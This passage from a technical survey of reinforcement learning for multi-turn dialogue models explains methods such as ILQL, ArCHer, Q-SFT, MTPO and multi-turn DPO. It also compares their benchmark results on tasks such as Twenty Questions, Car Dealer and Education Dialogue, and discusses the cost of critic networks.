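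$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ converges to the average Q-value. With $\tau = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, so $V$ moves up towards the Q-value of the best logged action. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

For the calm customers in the support example, 80% of logged replies have a Q-value of 0.20 and the other 20% have 0.70. The loss gives $V = 0.30$ at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.55 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.68 at $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ increases, $V$ approaches the maximum of 0.70, and the calculation uses no Q-values for unseen replies.

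The Q-function still learns by minimising the usual squared error against $r + \gamma V(s')$, so it averages over the ways a user might respond. Using an expectile of the raw outcomes instead would favour lucky replies as well as good ones.

At the time of use, ILQL adjusts the token probabilities of a model $\pi_{\text{log}}$ that imitates the logs:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

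The form is the same as in REFUEL, and $\eta$ again sets how far the policy may move. Because $\pi_{\text{log}}$ gives a little probability even to absurd tokens, whose Q-values may be wrong, training also includes a small penalty that lowers the Q-values of tokens missing from the logs.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the model asks questions about a hidden picture. The model loses a point each turn until another program can identify the picture from the dialogue. The human questioners in the logs were already good at the game, and ILQL scored −5.21, about the same as plain imitation at −5.25.

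The researchers then subtracted two points for each "yes" or "no" answer. The logs are full of yes-or-no questions, so plain imitation's score fell to −10.85. Imitating only the best dialogues scored −7.48, and ILQL scored −5.57. A simpler method that estimates the value of the logged behaviour and improves on it once, much like one round of IterPO, scored −5.91. A value function therefore helped a lot when the logs were poor examples of the goal, but repeated improvement with TD learning added much less.

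### Should an action be a token or a turn?

If each token is an action, a conversation with ten replies of 64 tokens contains 640 actions. TD learning passes information about the final reward back one action at a time, so it has 640 steps to cover, and each step can add error. Zhou and colleagues report that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while imitating the best examples took less than a day.

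If each action is a complete reply, a conversation with ten replies has only ten steps. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{300}$ possible 64-token replies. That is too many to search for the one with the highest Q-value, so CHAI considered only a handful.

On the picture game, Snell and colleagues' token-level method scored higher than a version that ranked whole replies, and it ran about four times as fast. CHAI did about as well as ILQL when carefully tuned, but was more sensitive to its settings.

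### ArCHer: a critic for turns and a policy for tokens

ArCHer uses both kinds of action. Its critic values whole replies, so TD learning has few steps to cover, and its policy learns token by token, so nothing has to search the space of replies. The critic consists of two functions. The first is a Q-function, which learns from a store $\mathcal{D}$ of all conversations so far:

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

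This is the TD loss, with a whole reply as the action. The bar marks a copy of the network that follows the original slowly, so that the target doesn't jump at every training step. The second function is $V$:

$$J_V = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The histories here come from the store, but the current policy writes the replies. $V$ therefore learns what the current policy would earn, even if an older policy held the conversation. The policy's own loss is

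$$J_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\Big[A(s,a) \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s, a_{<i})\Big], \qquad A = Q - V,$$

where the gradient treats $A$ as a fixed number. This is the usual policy gradient, with every token sharing the advantage of the whole reply. As with IterPO, updating the policy needs no user.

The deposit example shows why old conversations stay useful. In the older model's logs, the question had a value of only 0.45, because that model used the detail poorly when users supplied it. ArCHer can keep the part of the logs that still holds, that 90% of users supply the detail, and combine it with the current policy's success rate of 80% to get the correct value of 0.72. This works only if the Q-function assigns higher values to the new policy's better replies, even though the old logs may contain few like them.

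#### A bound on the critic's error

Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that favours turns over tokens. Let $L$ be the maximum number of tokens in a reply and $\varepsilon$ a statistical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with the number $N$ of logged turns. The mean squared error of the estimated advantages is at most of the order of

$$\text{tokens: } B, \qquad \text{turns: } \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt{L}}, \qquad \text{where } B = \frac{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{1/L})\sqrt{L}}.$$

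With 64 tokens per reply and a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the turn-level bound is 7.6 times lower than the token-level bound. But both are worst-case bounds, so a token-level critic won't necessarily be less accurate. The theorem also assumes that the logs cover what the policy does and that the network can represent the values. The bound shrinks slowly with more data. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ dominates and shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many logged turns.

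#### Twenty Questions

ArCHer's best-known result comes from Twenty Questions. The model has twenty yes-or-no questions to guess a hidden word from a list of 157, and it loses a point for every turn without a correct guess, so the worst score is −20. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters asked the questions, and flan-t5-small, a very small Google model trained for the role, answered them.

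The claim that ArCHer is 100 times as sample-efficient as PPO is based on ArCHer reaching an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. That score is modest, since plain imitation scored −16.8 in the paper's offline tests on the same game. The hundredfold difference therefore mainly shows how quickly each method starts to improve. ArCHer kept improving after that, and it finished well ahead of the other methods on four of five tasks and level with the best on the fifth.

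Even so, Zhou and colleagues say that ArCHer needs thousands of interactions and that learning from live users would have to work with about a hundred.

#### What happens without new conversations

ArCHer trains two copies of its critic and uses the lower of their two estimates to reduce overestimation. This is enough while the policy can still hold new conversations, but not when it learns offline, from stored ones alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained ArCHer only on stored games with the policy loss above, the policy drifted towards replies the critic overrated and its score collapsed to −20.

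The researchers prevented this by changing the loss so that the policy imitates logged replies, each weighted by $e^{\eta A}$ to favor those with a high advantage $A$. The policy therefore never learns directly from a reply that nobody wrote. With the expectile loss for $V$, this method scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating only the best games. Using the logged next reply in the target instead of the expectile scored −14.5, so here too most of the improvement came without trying to approximate the best next reply.

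### Q-SFT: turning probabilities into values

Critics built from pretrained language models have another weakness. The model outputs token probabilities, so a critic needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights and is trained on targets that keep changing. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suspected in *Q-SFT* that this wastes much of what the model learned in pretraining, so their method uses the token probabilities themselves as values.

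Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every logged token. Q-SFT does so in proportion to an estimate $w$ of the token's return:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{K-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} \log p(a' \mid s)\Big], \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a' \mid s')}.$$

Here $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the researchers scale rewards so that each conversation's total is at most 1. A token with $w = 1$ gets ordinary fine-tuning. As $w$ falls, more weight goes to the other tokens. Common tokens appear in more training examples, so the learned probability is roughly $w$ times the token's frequency in the logs. The target divides by $\pi_{\text{log}}$ to remove the effect of that frequency.

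With exact optimisation, the learned probability satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)\, Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; p(a \mid s) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a)$$

for all tokens whose value isn't negligible, where $Q^*$ is the value if the best possible policy continues. So it never overestimates. The price is that it may underestimate rare tokens severely. If the best policy would get 0.72 after a token and the logs contain that token 20% of the time, $p$ lies between 0.144 and 0.72. If the logs contain it once in a thousand times, $p$ could be below 0.001, and the final policy, which multiplies $\pi_{\text{log}}$ by $e^{\eta p}$, would hardly favour it at all. Caution about unseen replies and neglect of good but rare ones are hard to separate.

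With a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, Q-SFT scored −13.1 on Twenty Questions, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for plain imitation. On WebShop, where the model must buy a product that matches a description, it scored 0.63, ahead of an offline version of ArCHer (0.57) and imitation (0.55). But GPT-3.5 scored −13.2 on Twenty Questions and 0.60 on WebShop with only a prompt to reason before acting.

### How the methods compare on the same tasks

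*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) introduces eight tasks for comparing these algorithms, three of them dialogues with a simulated partner. The trained models are versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives scores on five of the tasks, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible return, 50 is the average return in the logs and 100 is the best possible. The last three columns are the dialogues.

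| Method | Maze | Wordle | Twenty Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 58.2 | 79.9 | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| Imitation of the best examples | 68.9 | 79.1 | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| Monte Carlo values | 75.0 | 94.9 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 |
| ILQL | 99.9 | 97.7 | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 |
| PPO with new interactions | 79.7 | 84.2 | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 78.2 | 15.4 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 53.5 |

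ILQL solves the maze almost perfectly, but Monte Carlo values beat it in all three dialogues. In Car Dealer, where the model sells a car, ILQL scores below the average conversation in the logs. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that TD learning may be harder to scale to complex language. Another possible reason, which the support example points to, is that two conversations almost never reach the same history, so a method can't stitch them together as easily as two maze routes that cross the same squares.

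GPT-4's lead in the two guessing games may be a little misleading, because the training data for the simulated partners originally came from GPT-3.5, a closely related model.

Later tests haven't made the case for TD learning in dialogue much stronger. Jiang and colleagues found that ArCHer did worse than IterPO, which uses Monte Carlo returns, in four of their six negotiation games. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) treats offline learning from conversations as reward-weighted fine-tuning, with techniques much like those of ordinary supervised training. Large training runs have mostly not used critics either, though for partly different reasons.

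### Values for strategies instead of words

In 2025, two groups used value functions to choose a reply's strategy, meaning what it should try to achieve, before the reply was written. There are far fewer sensible strategies than sentences, so a value function has less to learn.

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) describes a way to guide models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can use only through an API and can't train with these methods. Before each message, GPT-4 writes a "thought", a short statement of its plan. A small network then estimates $Q(s, \text{thought}, g)$, the probability that this plan will lead from the current state $s$ to a future situation $g$. Researchers call this value goal-conditioned because it depends on the stated goal $g$.

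A language model summarises each stored conversation, GPT-3 turns the summaries and thoughts into lists of numbers, and the network learns from those numbers, rather than from the text, with the expectile loss. The goals in training are situations that occurred later in the same conversation, so even a failed conversation contains examples of how to reach a goal.

In one test, GPT-4 has to persuade a simulated donor to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. In a sample conversation, the donor calls donations a waste of money, and GPT-4 plans to describe what the charity has achieved. It then generates some possible good and bad outcomes, and the network estimates the probability of each. The network gives a probability of 0.11 that the donor becomes curious and 0.58 that the donor remains unconvinced. Given these estimates, GPT-4 revises its plan to offer financial reports and endorsements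 instead.

The average donation was $0.87, compared with $0.54 when GPT-4 reasoned without the network. The training data were 2,500 dialogues by GPT-3.5 that had raised $0.21 on average. A search method that simulated 30 continuations before each message raised $0.78 but took much longer. ArCHer raised $0.36, but the researchers ran it with GPT-2, which often wrote off-topic replies, so this result is weak evidence about ArCHer's training method.

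It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the value function. When Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a single number for the chance of success, the average donation was $0.53, no higher than without the number. The descriptions of what might go wrong were therefore essential, and GPT-4 wrote those itself. The researchers don't report a control in which GPT-4 guesses the probabilities too. The donor was simulated by a prompted GPT-3.5. The researchers acknowledge that better persuasion could do harm and that their method does nothing to prevent it.

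Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, use a similar division of labour for online maths lessons. They compress the dialogue into a low-dimensional description of the student and train a long-term policy that uses it to choose a high-level tutoring action. A later version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, explains that one-step training is a poor fit because the best single reply may give away the answer, whereas the goal is for the student to solve the problem independently.

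A compact state also makes stitching easier. Two students who are stuck on the same step can share a state even if their transcripts have almost no sentences in common. But the policy can't use anything that the state leaves out, such as a sign that a student is about to give up.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how much old data can help. Its policy keeps a running estimate of the student's hidden state. The average reward was 0.942 when the first estimate came from a model trained on earlier students, and 0.843 without historical data. Removing the features that a language model had extracted lowered the reward only to 0.935.

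The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes a longer test with real rather than simulated students. Over five months in a high school, a reinforcement learning policy adjusted the difficulty of practice problems alongside a language-model tutor. These students did better on a final exam taken without assistance than those who had worked through a fixed sequence. The exam result is a delayed outcome that matters, but the policy chose only the next problem, not the tutor's next sentence. That is a much smaller decision than any CHAI or ArCHer made.

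## What if people can only say which of two whole conversations was better?

IterPO and ArCHer need a number for every finished conversation, such as a sale price. Most history lessons and conversations about grief have no such number, but people can often say which of two transcripts went better. A trainer can turn these comparisons into scores or train the model on them directly.

### What one comparison is worth

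In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues argue for comparing finished conversations, because the effect of a turn may only become clear at the end. For example, a car dealer's very high opening price may look like a mistake until the customer agrees to pay more than they would have if the dealer had started lower.

In the deposit example, asking the question first solves 72% of problems and answering at once solves 40%. If raters always prefer a solved conversation to an unsolved one, and choose at random when both or neither were solved, conversations that open with the question win 66% of comparisons against those that open with an answer. This holds even if every rater would prefer the direct answer when shown only the opening replies.

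*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that raters struggle to look ahead. Two annotators compared pairs of single replies from emotional-support and fundraising conversations. When they disagreed with labels that took later turns into account, they had often rated the two replies as tied. The researchers suggest that the annotators couldn't anticipate how the conversation would develop.

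Whole-conversation comparisons provide little information, though. Comparing two ten-turn conversations yields at most one bit about twenty replies. Comparing two candidate replies at each turn of one conversation would yield up to ten bits, but raters would have to guess how each reply would affect the remaining turns.

Forcing raters to choose makes this worse. If one reply succeeds 51% of the time and another 49%, a trainer who records each outcome needs about 5,000 conversations with each reply to detect the difference. If raters instead compare pairs of conversations and toss a coin for ties, the better reply wins only 51% of comparisons, and the trainer needs about 10,000 conversations with each. *PADMÉ* (2026), which has people compare agents' conversations, partly fixes this. Annotators must always pick a side, but they also rate their confidence as 0, 50 or 100, so the data still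 show near-ties.

### One score for a whole conversation

Multi-turn RLHF fits the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of whole conversations with the same opening message, so the reward model learns a score $R(\tau)$ for each conversation $\tau$ instead of for each reply. The score then serves as the reward at the end of the conversation. The Q-function is the expected final score minus the KL penalties still to come:

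$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[R(\tau) - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k] \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big].$$

From here on, the trainer can use any of the methods for numerical rewards.

According to *MUSIC* (2025), standard preference datasets mostly contrast only the final turn. A reward model trained on such pairs gets little training signal about how earlier turns affect the quality of a conversation.

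A single score also can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose three raters compare a brief lesson, a thorough one and a playful one. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers thorough, then playful, then brief, and the third prefers playful, then brief, then thorough. Two of the three raters prefer brief to thorough, two prefer thorough to playful, and two prefer playful to brief. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so they predict a 50–50 split for each pair, while the real split is 67–33.

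Even when Bradley-Terry describes every comparison correctly, the policy with the highest average score may not win the most comparisons. Suppose one tutor's lessons always score 2, while another's score 0 70% of the time and 8 otherwise. Multi-turn RLHF would choose the erratic tutor, whose average is 2.4, even though raters prefer the steady tutor's lesson 62% of the time.

### MTPO: looking for a policy that nothing beats

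Shani and colleagues' method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), does without the hidden score. It looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that raters prefer a conversation held by $\pi$ to one held by $\pi'$. This makes training a two-player game whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy. Because the game is symmetric, both players end up with the same policy, and no other policy beats it on average. In the example of the three kinds of lesson, the solution is to give each kind a third of the time. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model.

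A policy now has no value on its own, only against an opponent, so the Q-function depends on two policies:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(\tau \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})[s_k] \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big].$$

The policy $\pi$ continues from the current state, but its opponent starts again from the opening message. The comparison therefore includes conversations that never pass through the current state. This is necessary, although it looks unfair.

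In the deposit example, the current policy solves 46.4% of problems. Suppose it plays against itself and we ignore the KL penalty. Once the user has named the landlord, the policy will solve 80%, so its conversation beats a fresh one with probability 0.668. If the user has left, the probability is only 0.268. Asking therefore wins with probability $0.9 \times 0.668 + 0.1 \times 0.268 = 0.628$, compared with 0.468 for answering at once. If the opponent had to continue from the same state, both players would have the same chance of winning, so each state would be worth 0.5 and the question would get no credit for leading to the better one.

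In round $k$, MTPO plays the current policy $\pi_k$ against itself and updates it by

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\beta\eta_k}\; \pi_k(a \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_k}\; e^{\eta_k Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the Q-function of $\pi_k$ against $\pi_k$. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the reference model and to the previous policy, and the third favours replies that lead to wins.

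In the deposit example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that asks 20% of the time, these updates converge to a policy that asks in 55% of conversations. Training on success rates with the same $\beta$ produced a policy that asks in 86%. Asking raises the chance of winning a comparison by only half as much as it raises the success rate, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

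Shani and colleagues prove that with step sizes $\eta_k = 2/(\beta(k+2))$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \frac{32 H B^2}{\beta^2 (k+1)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is now the equilibrium with the KL penalty, $B$ is a bound on the size of the Q-values, and the KL divergence covers whole conversations. The latest policy itself converges, so the trainer doesn't have to average over earlier ones or search among them.

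The theorem covers the tabular setting, in which the policy stores a separate probability for every reply in every state and the Q-values are exact. The bound also shrinks slowly. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, it takes about 32,000 rounds to fall to 1. $B$ can be much larger if the reference model gives some replies very low probabilities.

In practice, a network replaces the table, a critic estimates the value of each turn, and the researchers drop the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. Another network predicts which conversation raters would prefer. The researchers train it before MTPO starts and don't update it as the policy and its opponent change.

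### Lessons for simulated students

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues created Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student. The student may prefer lectures, discussion, hands-on work or stories, but the teacher doesn't know which. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the original conversations, which the researchers used to train small T5 models to play the teacher and the student. Gemini Ultra also chose the better of two conversations, and a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, did most of the final judging, so every student and judge was a language model.

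The researchers compared multi-turn training with single-turn training on two kinds of labels. For "predicted effect" labels, Gemini predicted which of two possible replies would lead to the better interaction, given the conversation so far. For "actual endings" labels, Gemini compared the two conversations after both had continued to the end. The researchers trained models on each kind of label with ordinary RLHF and with Nash-MD, a single-turn predecessor of MTPO. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that plays a mixture of the current policy and the reference model against itself.

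The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, as judged by Flan-T5 XL. The opponent in the middle column is RLHF with predicted-effect labels.

| Training | Against the starting model | Against single-turn RLHF | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF, predicted effect | 83.6 | – | 39.9 |
| Single-turn RLHF, actual endings | 80.3 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| Nash-MD, predicted effect | 65.3 | 37.2 | 32.8 |
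| Nash-MD, actual endings | 67.6 | 34.6 | 45.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | 60.1 | – |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 64.6 | 58.8 |

All three multi-turn methods beat all four single-turn methods head to head, but multi-turn RLHF beat the starting model less often than single-turn RLHF did. If each method had a single Bradley-Terry score, those two win rates against the starting model would imply that multi-turn RLHF wins 42% of its comparisons with single-turn RLHF. It won 60%. A method's win rate against one opponent is therefore a poor guide to its win rate against another.

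It's surprising that labels from actual endings were no better than Gemini's predictions. Shani and colleagues suggest these labels go out of date because they describe the policy that finished the conversations, which training then changes. REFUEL also compares two endings, but it collects new ones in each round.

With Gemini Ultra as the final judge, both multi-turn methods beat single-turn RLHF more often when the teacher was larger. Multi-turn RLHF won 55% of comparisons with a teacher of 770 million parameters and 82% with one of three billion. MTPO-τ won 72% and 95%, respectively.

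These figures are weak evidence of teaching quality. The researchers prompted Gemini to look for clear and enthusiastic explanations, questions and participation, and to consider more than whether the student understood the topic. A teacher could win by being lively even if the student learned nothing. The researchers state that their goal was to match Gemini's preferences, so human ratings would have been only a proxy for those preferences.

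### Selling cars without seeing the price

Their other experiment used the Car Dealer task from LMRL Gym, where the reward is the sale price. A T5 model played the customer, and Flan-T5 extracted the price from the transcript. To imitate raters, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the sale prices from two conversations into a preference between them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the prices earned an average of 58.4. MTPO earned 57.1 using these preferences directly and 58.6 using a preference model trained on them. Multi-turn RLHF, which had to recover a score from the same kind of data, earned 53.2. The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.3.

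So comparisons can replace prices with almost no loss in performance, at least when a program can supply as many comparisons as the trainer wants. MTPO's lead over multi-turn RLHF can't come from handling cyclic preferences, because the preferences were designed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles. Shani and colleagues suggest that the preference model may generalise better than the reward model.

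### When a comparison at every turn works better

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) extends the game so that the players receive a comparison after every turn and try to win as many comparisons as possible. A variant called OMPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, while earlier methods needed a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

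However, the extra feedback changes the goal. A conversation that opens with a clarifying question might lose the comparison after the first turn and win only after the second. Comparing only the finished conversations would count just the win.

On MT-bench-101, a set of multi-turn dialogues, comparisons at every turn worked better than SPPO's comparisons of whole conversations. The base model, Mistral-7B, scored 6.22 out of 10. SPPO raised this to 6.58, and the turn-by-turn methods MPO and OMPO raised it to 6.74 and 6.78. One model supplied the preferences and another, GPT-4o mini, gave the scores.

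To save computing time, Wu and colleagues estimated each Q-value from the current turn alone. Including later turns helped slightly in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third. The benchmark uses user messages written in advance, so there is little to gain from looking ahead. This is consistent with the opposite result on Education Dialogue, where the student reacts.

### Why DPO doesn't carry over unchanged

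MTPO needs a critic, a preference model and a supply of new conversations. DPO needs none of these for single replies, so researchers have tried to extend it to conversations. DPO relies on the same cancellation as REFUEL. Two replies to one prompt share the normalising term $Z(s)$, which drops out when we subtract one reply's reward from the other's. This leaves only the log-ratios between the trained policy and the reference model, which DPO puts into the Bradley-Terry formula.

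If a trainer treats a whole transcript as one long reply, the model also learns to write the user's messages. Masking the user's tokens prevents this, but the normalising terms $Z$ still don't cancel, because the two conversations share only their opening message. After that their histories differ, and each history has its own $Z$.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what remains:

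$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big).$$

$V^*$ is the value under the best policy, including the KL penalty. $V^*(s_1)$ cancels because both conversations start the same way. The last sum measures how much better or worse than expected each user message turned out for the model. In the deposit example, ignoring the penalty, it is +0.08 when the user supplies the detail and −0.72 when the user leaves.

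#### Multi-turn DPO

Xiong and colleagues mask the outside messages and drop the last sum. This is exact if the environment always responds the same way to the same action, as a Python interpreter normally does. They trained models to solve maths problems with Python over at most six rounds, and chose the preferred solution in each pair by checking its final answer.

DPO with masking raised a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH. Without masking, the model reached 81.7% and 48.9%. Across four models, masking added between 1.1 and 2.5 points on each benchmark. Updating the reference model after every round helped Gemma more than masking did. With a fixed reference, it scored 79.9% and 48.0%.

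With users, dropping the sum creates an error that more data won't remove. Suppose raters prefer a solved conversation to an unsolved one 95% of the time (a Bradley-Terry gap of 2.94), and everything after the opening reply depends on chance. The true difference in Q between asking and answering is $0.32 \times 2.94 = 0.94$. But conversations that open with the question win 64.4% of comparisons, so multi-turn DPO would estimate a difference of only 0.59. It would even rank the two tutors in the wrong order, placing the steady tutor, who wins more often, above the one with the higher average score.

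Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this bias in conversations with a human or another language model. They suggest training a value network to estimate the missing sum, which would bring back the critic, but they leave this for future work.

#### DMPO

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, rather than changes in its replies within each state. The best solution then has a single normalising constant for all states. This constant would still appear a different number of times in conversations of different lengths, so DMPO also divides each conversation's total reward by its discounted length.

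The result looks like DPO with a weight on each turn. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the log-ratio at turn $t$ has the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\gamma^{T-t+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

With five turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early replies count more because they affect how often the policy reaches every later state. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the last reply has only a fifth of the first one's weight.

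Shi and colleagues describe DMPO as a good approximation. Each history contains the earlier replies, so a policy can't freely set how often each history occurs, and the ideal solution may be unattainable. *SDPO* (2025) objects that DMPO misapplies the Bradley-Terry model and gives no proper reason for dividing by length. With little discounting, dividing by length makes the formula compare average reward per turn, but a rater who reads two whole conversations may well be judging the total.

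DMPO's gains over DPO were small. Shi and colleagues compared the two on simulated shopping, science and household tasks, using experts' attempts as the preferred examples and models' attempts as the rejected ones. When the rejected examples included repetitive or meaningless actions, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower in one, by 0.041. With cleaner examples, it scored 0.701 on the shopping task, against 0.698 for an earlier method that uses DPO. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) has since used DMPO to train agents that work in a computer terminal, where a program can score each attempt.

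### Have people compared whole conversations?

People have begun to supply such comparisons, mostly to build datasets and test models. *InterMT* (2025) includes 32,459 human preference annotations of single turns and whole conversations in dialogues that combine text and images. An automated process produced the dialogues, so the annotators had no goals of their own in the conversations they judged.

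*PADMÉ* uses human comparisons to check automatic judges, and asks about one named criterion at a time. It tells participants that a conversation can fail at its task and still be better on that criterion. Limiting each comparison to one criterion makes the answers easier to interpret, but they can't establish which conversation was better overall.

No one seems to have directly tested yet a model that learns from people's comparisons of finished conversations against one that learns from their comparisons of single replies, with people spending the same total time on each kind of comparison.

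*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) replaced the raters with five language models that compared pairs of dialogues. It kept only the pairs on which every judge gave consistent answers when the order of the dialogues was swapped. This filter removes some errors but can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

Language models and people can also disagree substantially. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), human evaluators preferred a DPO-trained model to GPT-4o more than 70% of the time across 77 dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the full test set, preferred the DPO-trained model only about 40% of the time and called many ties. The different samples may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to use Education Dialogue's win rates to predict what real students would prefer.

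## Why do large training runs rarely use critics, and can critics be made reliable?

Early RLHF systems used PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bringing Value Models Back* that developers have since switched to critic-free methods such as GRPO, because an accurate critic is difficult and expensive to train. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, is an exception. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that its training included SAO, their critic-based method. Their published comparisons use a 30-billion-parameter model, so it's unclear how much the critic improved GLM-5.2.

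### What a critic costs

A critic is usually a second copy of the language model, with an output layer that produces a value instead of token probabilities. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a seven-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need 112 gigabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a critic as large as GLM-5.2 would need 12 terabytes. GRPO avoids this memory use by replacing the critic with several sampled replies to each prompt, which take more computing time to generate.

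The critic is also least accurate when training starts, because its output layer is untrained. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats this uncalibrated start as the main difficulty for methods like SAO.

How much damage a bad critic does depends on how far the trainer relies on it. PPO usually controls this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up TD residuals with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

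With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's value for the next state. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the later values cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus a baseline.

If the critic in the deposit example rates the state after the user's answer at 0.42 instead of 0.80, the average estimate of the advantage of asking is −0.086 at $\lambda = 0$, +0.085 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and +0.256, the true value, at $\lambda = 1$. A high $\lambda$ therefore reduces the effect of the critic's errors, but each reply's score then includes the randomness of everything that follows it, which the critic was supposed to remove.

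Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Turn-PPO* that when PPO treats each token as an action, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ must both stay at 1, because a multi-turn task can run to thousands of tokens. With a decay factor of 0.95 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight below $10^{-22}$.

Where a program can grade attempts, GRPO gets a decent baseline by averaging the grades of a few attempts. Shan and colleagues compared it with VC-PPO, a version of PPO with a pretrained critic, on six maths benchmarks. GRPO averaged 50.2% and VC-PPO 50.4%, which is a small gain for adding a second large network.

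### How badly did critics rank the next step?

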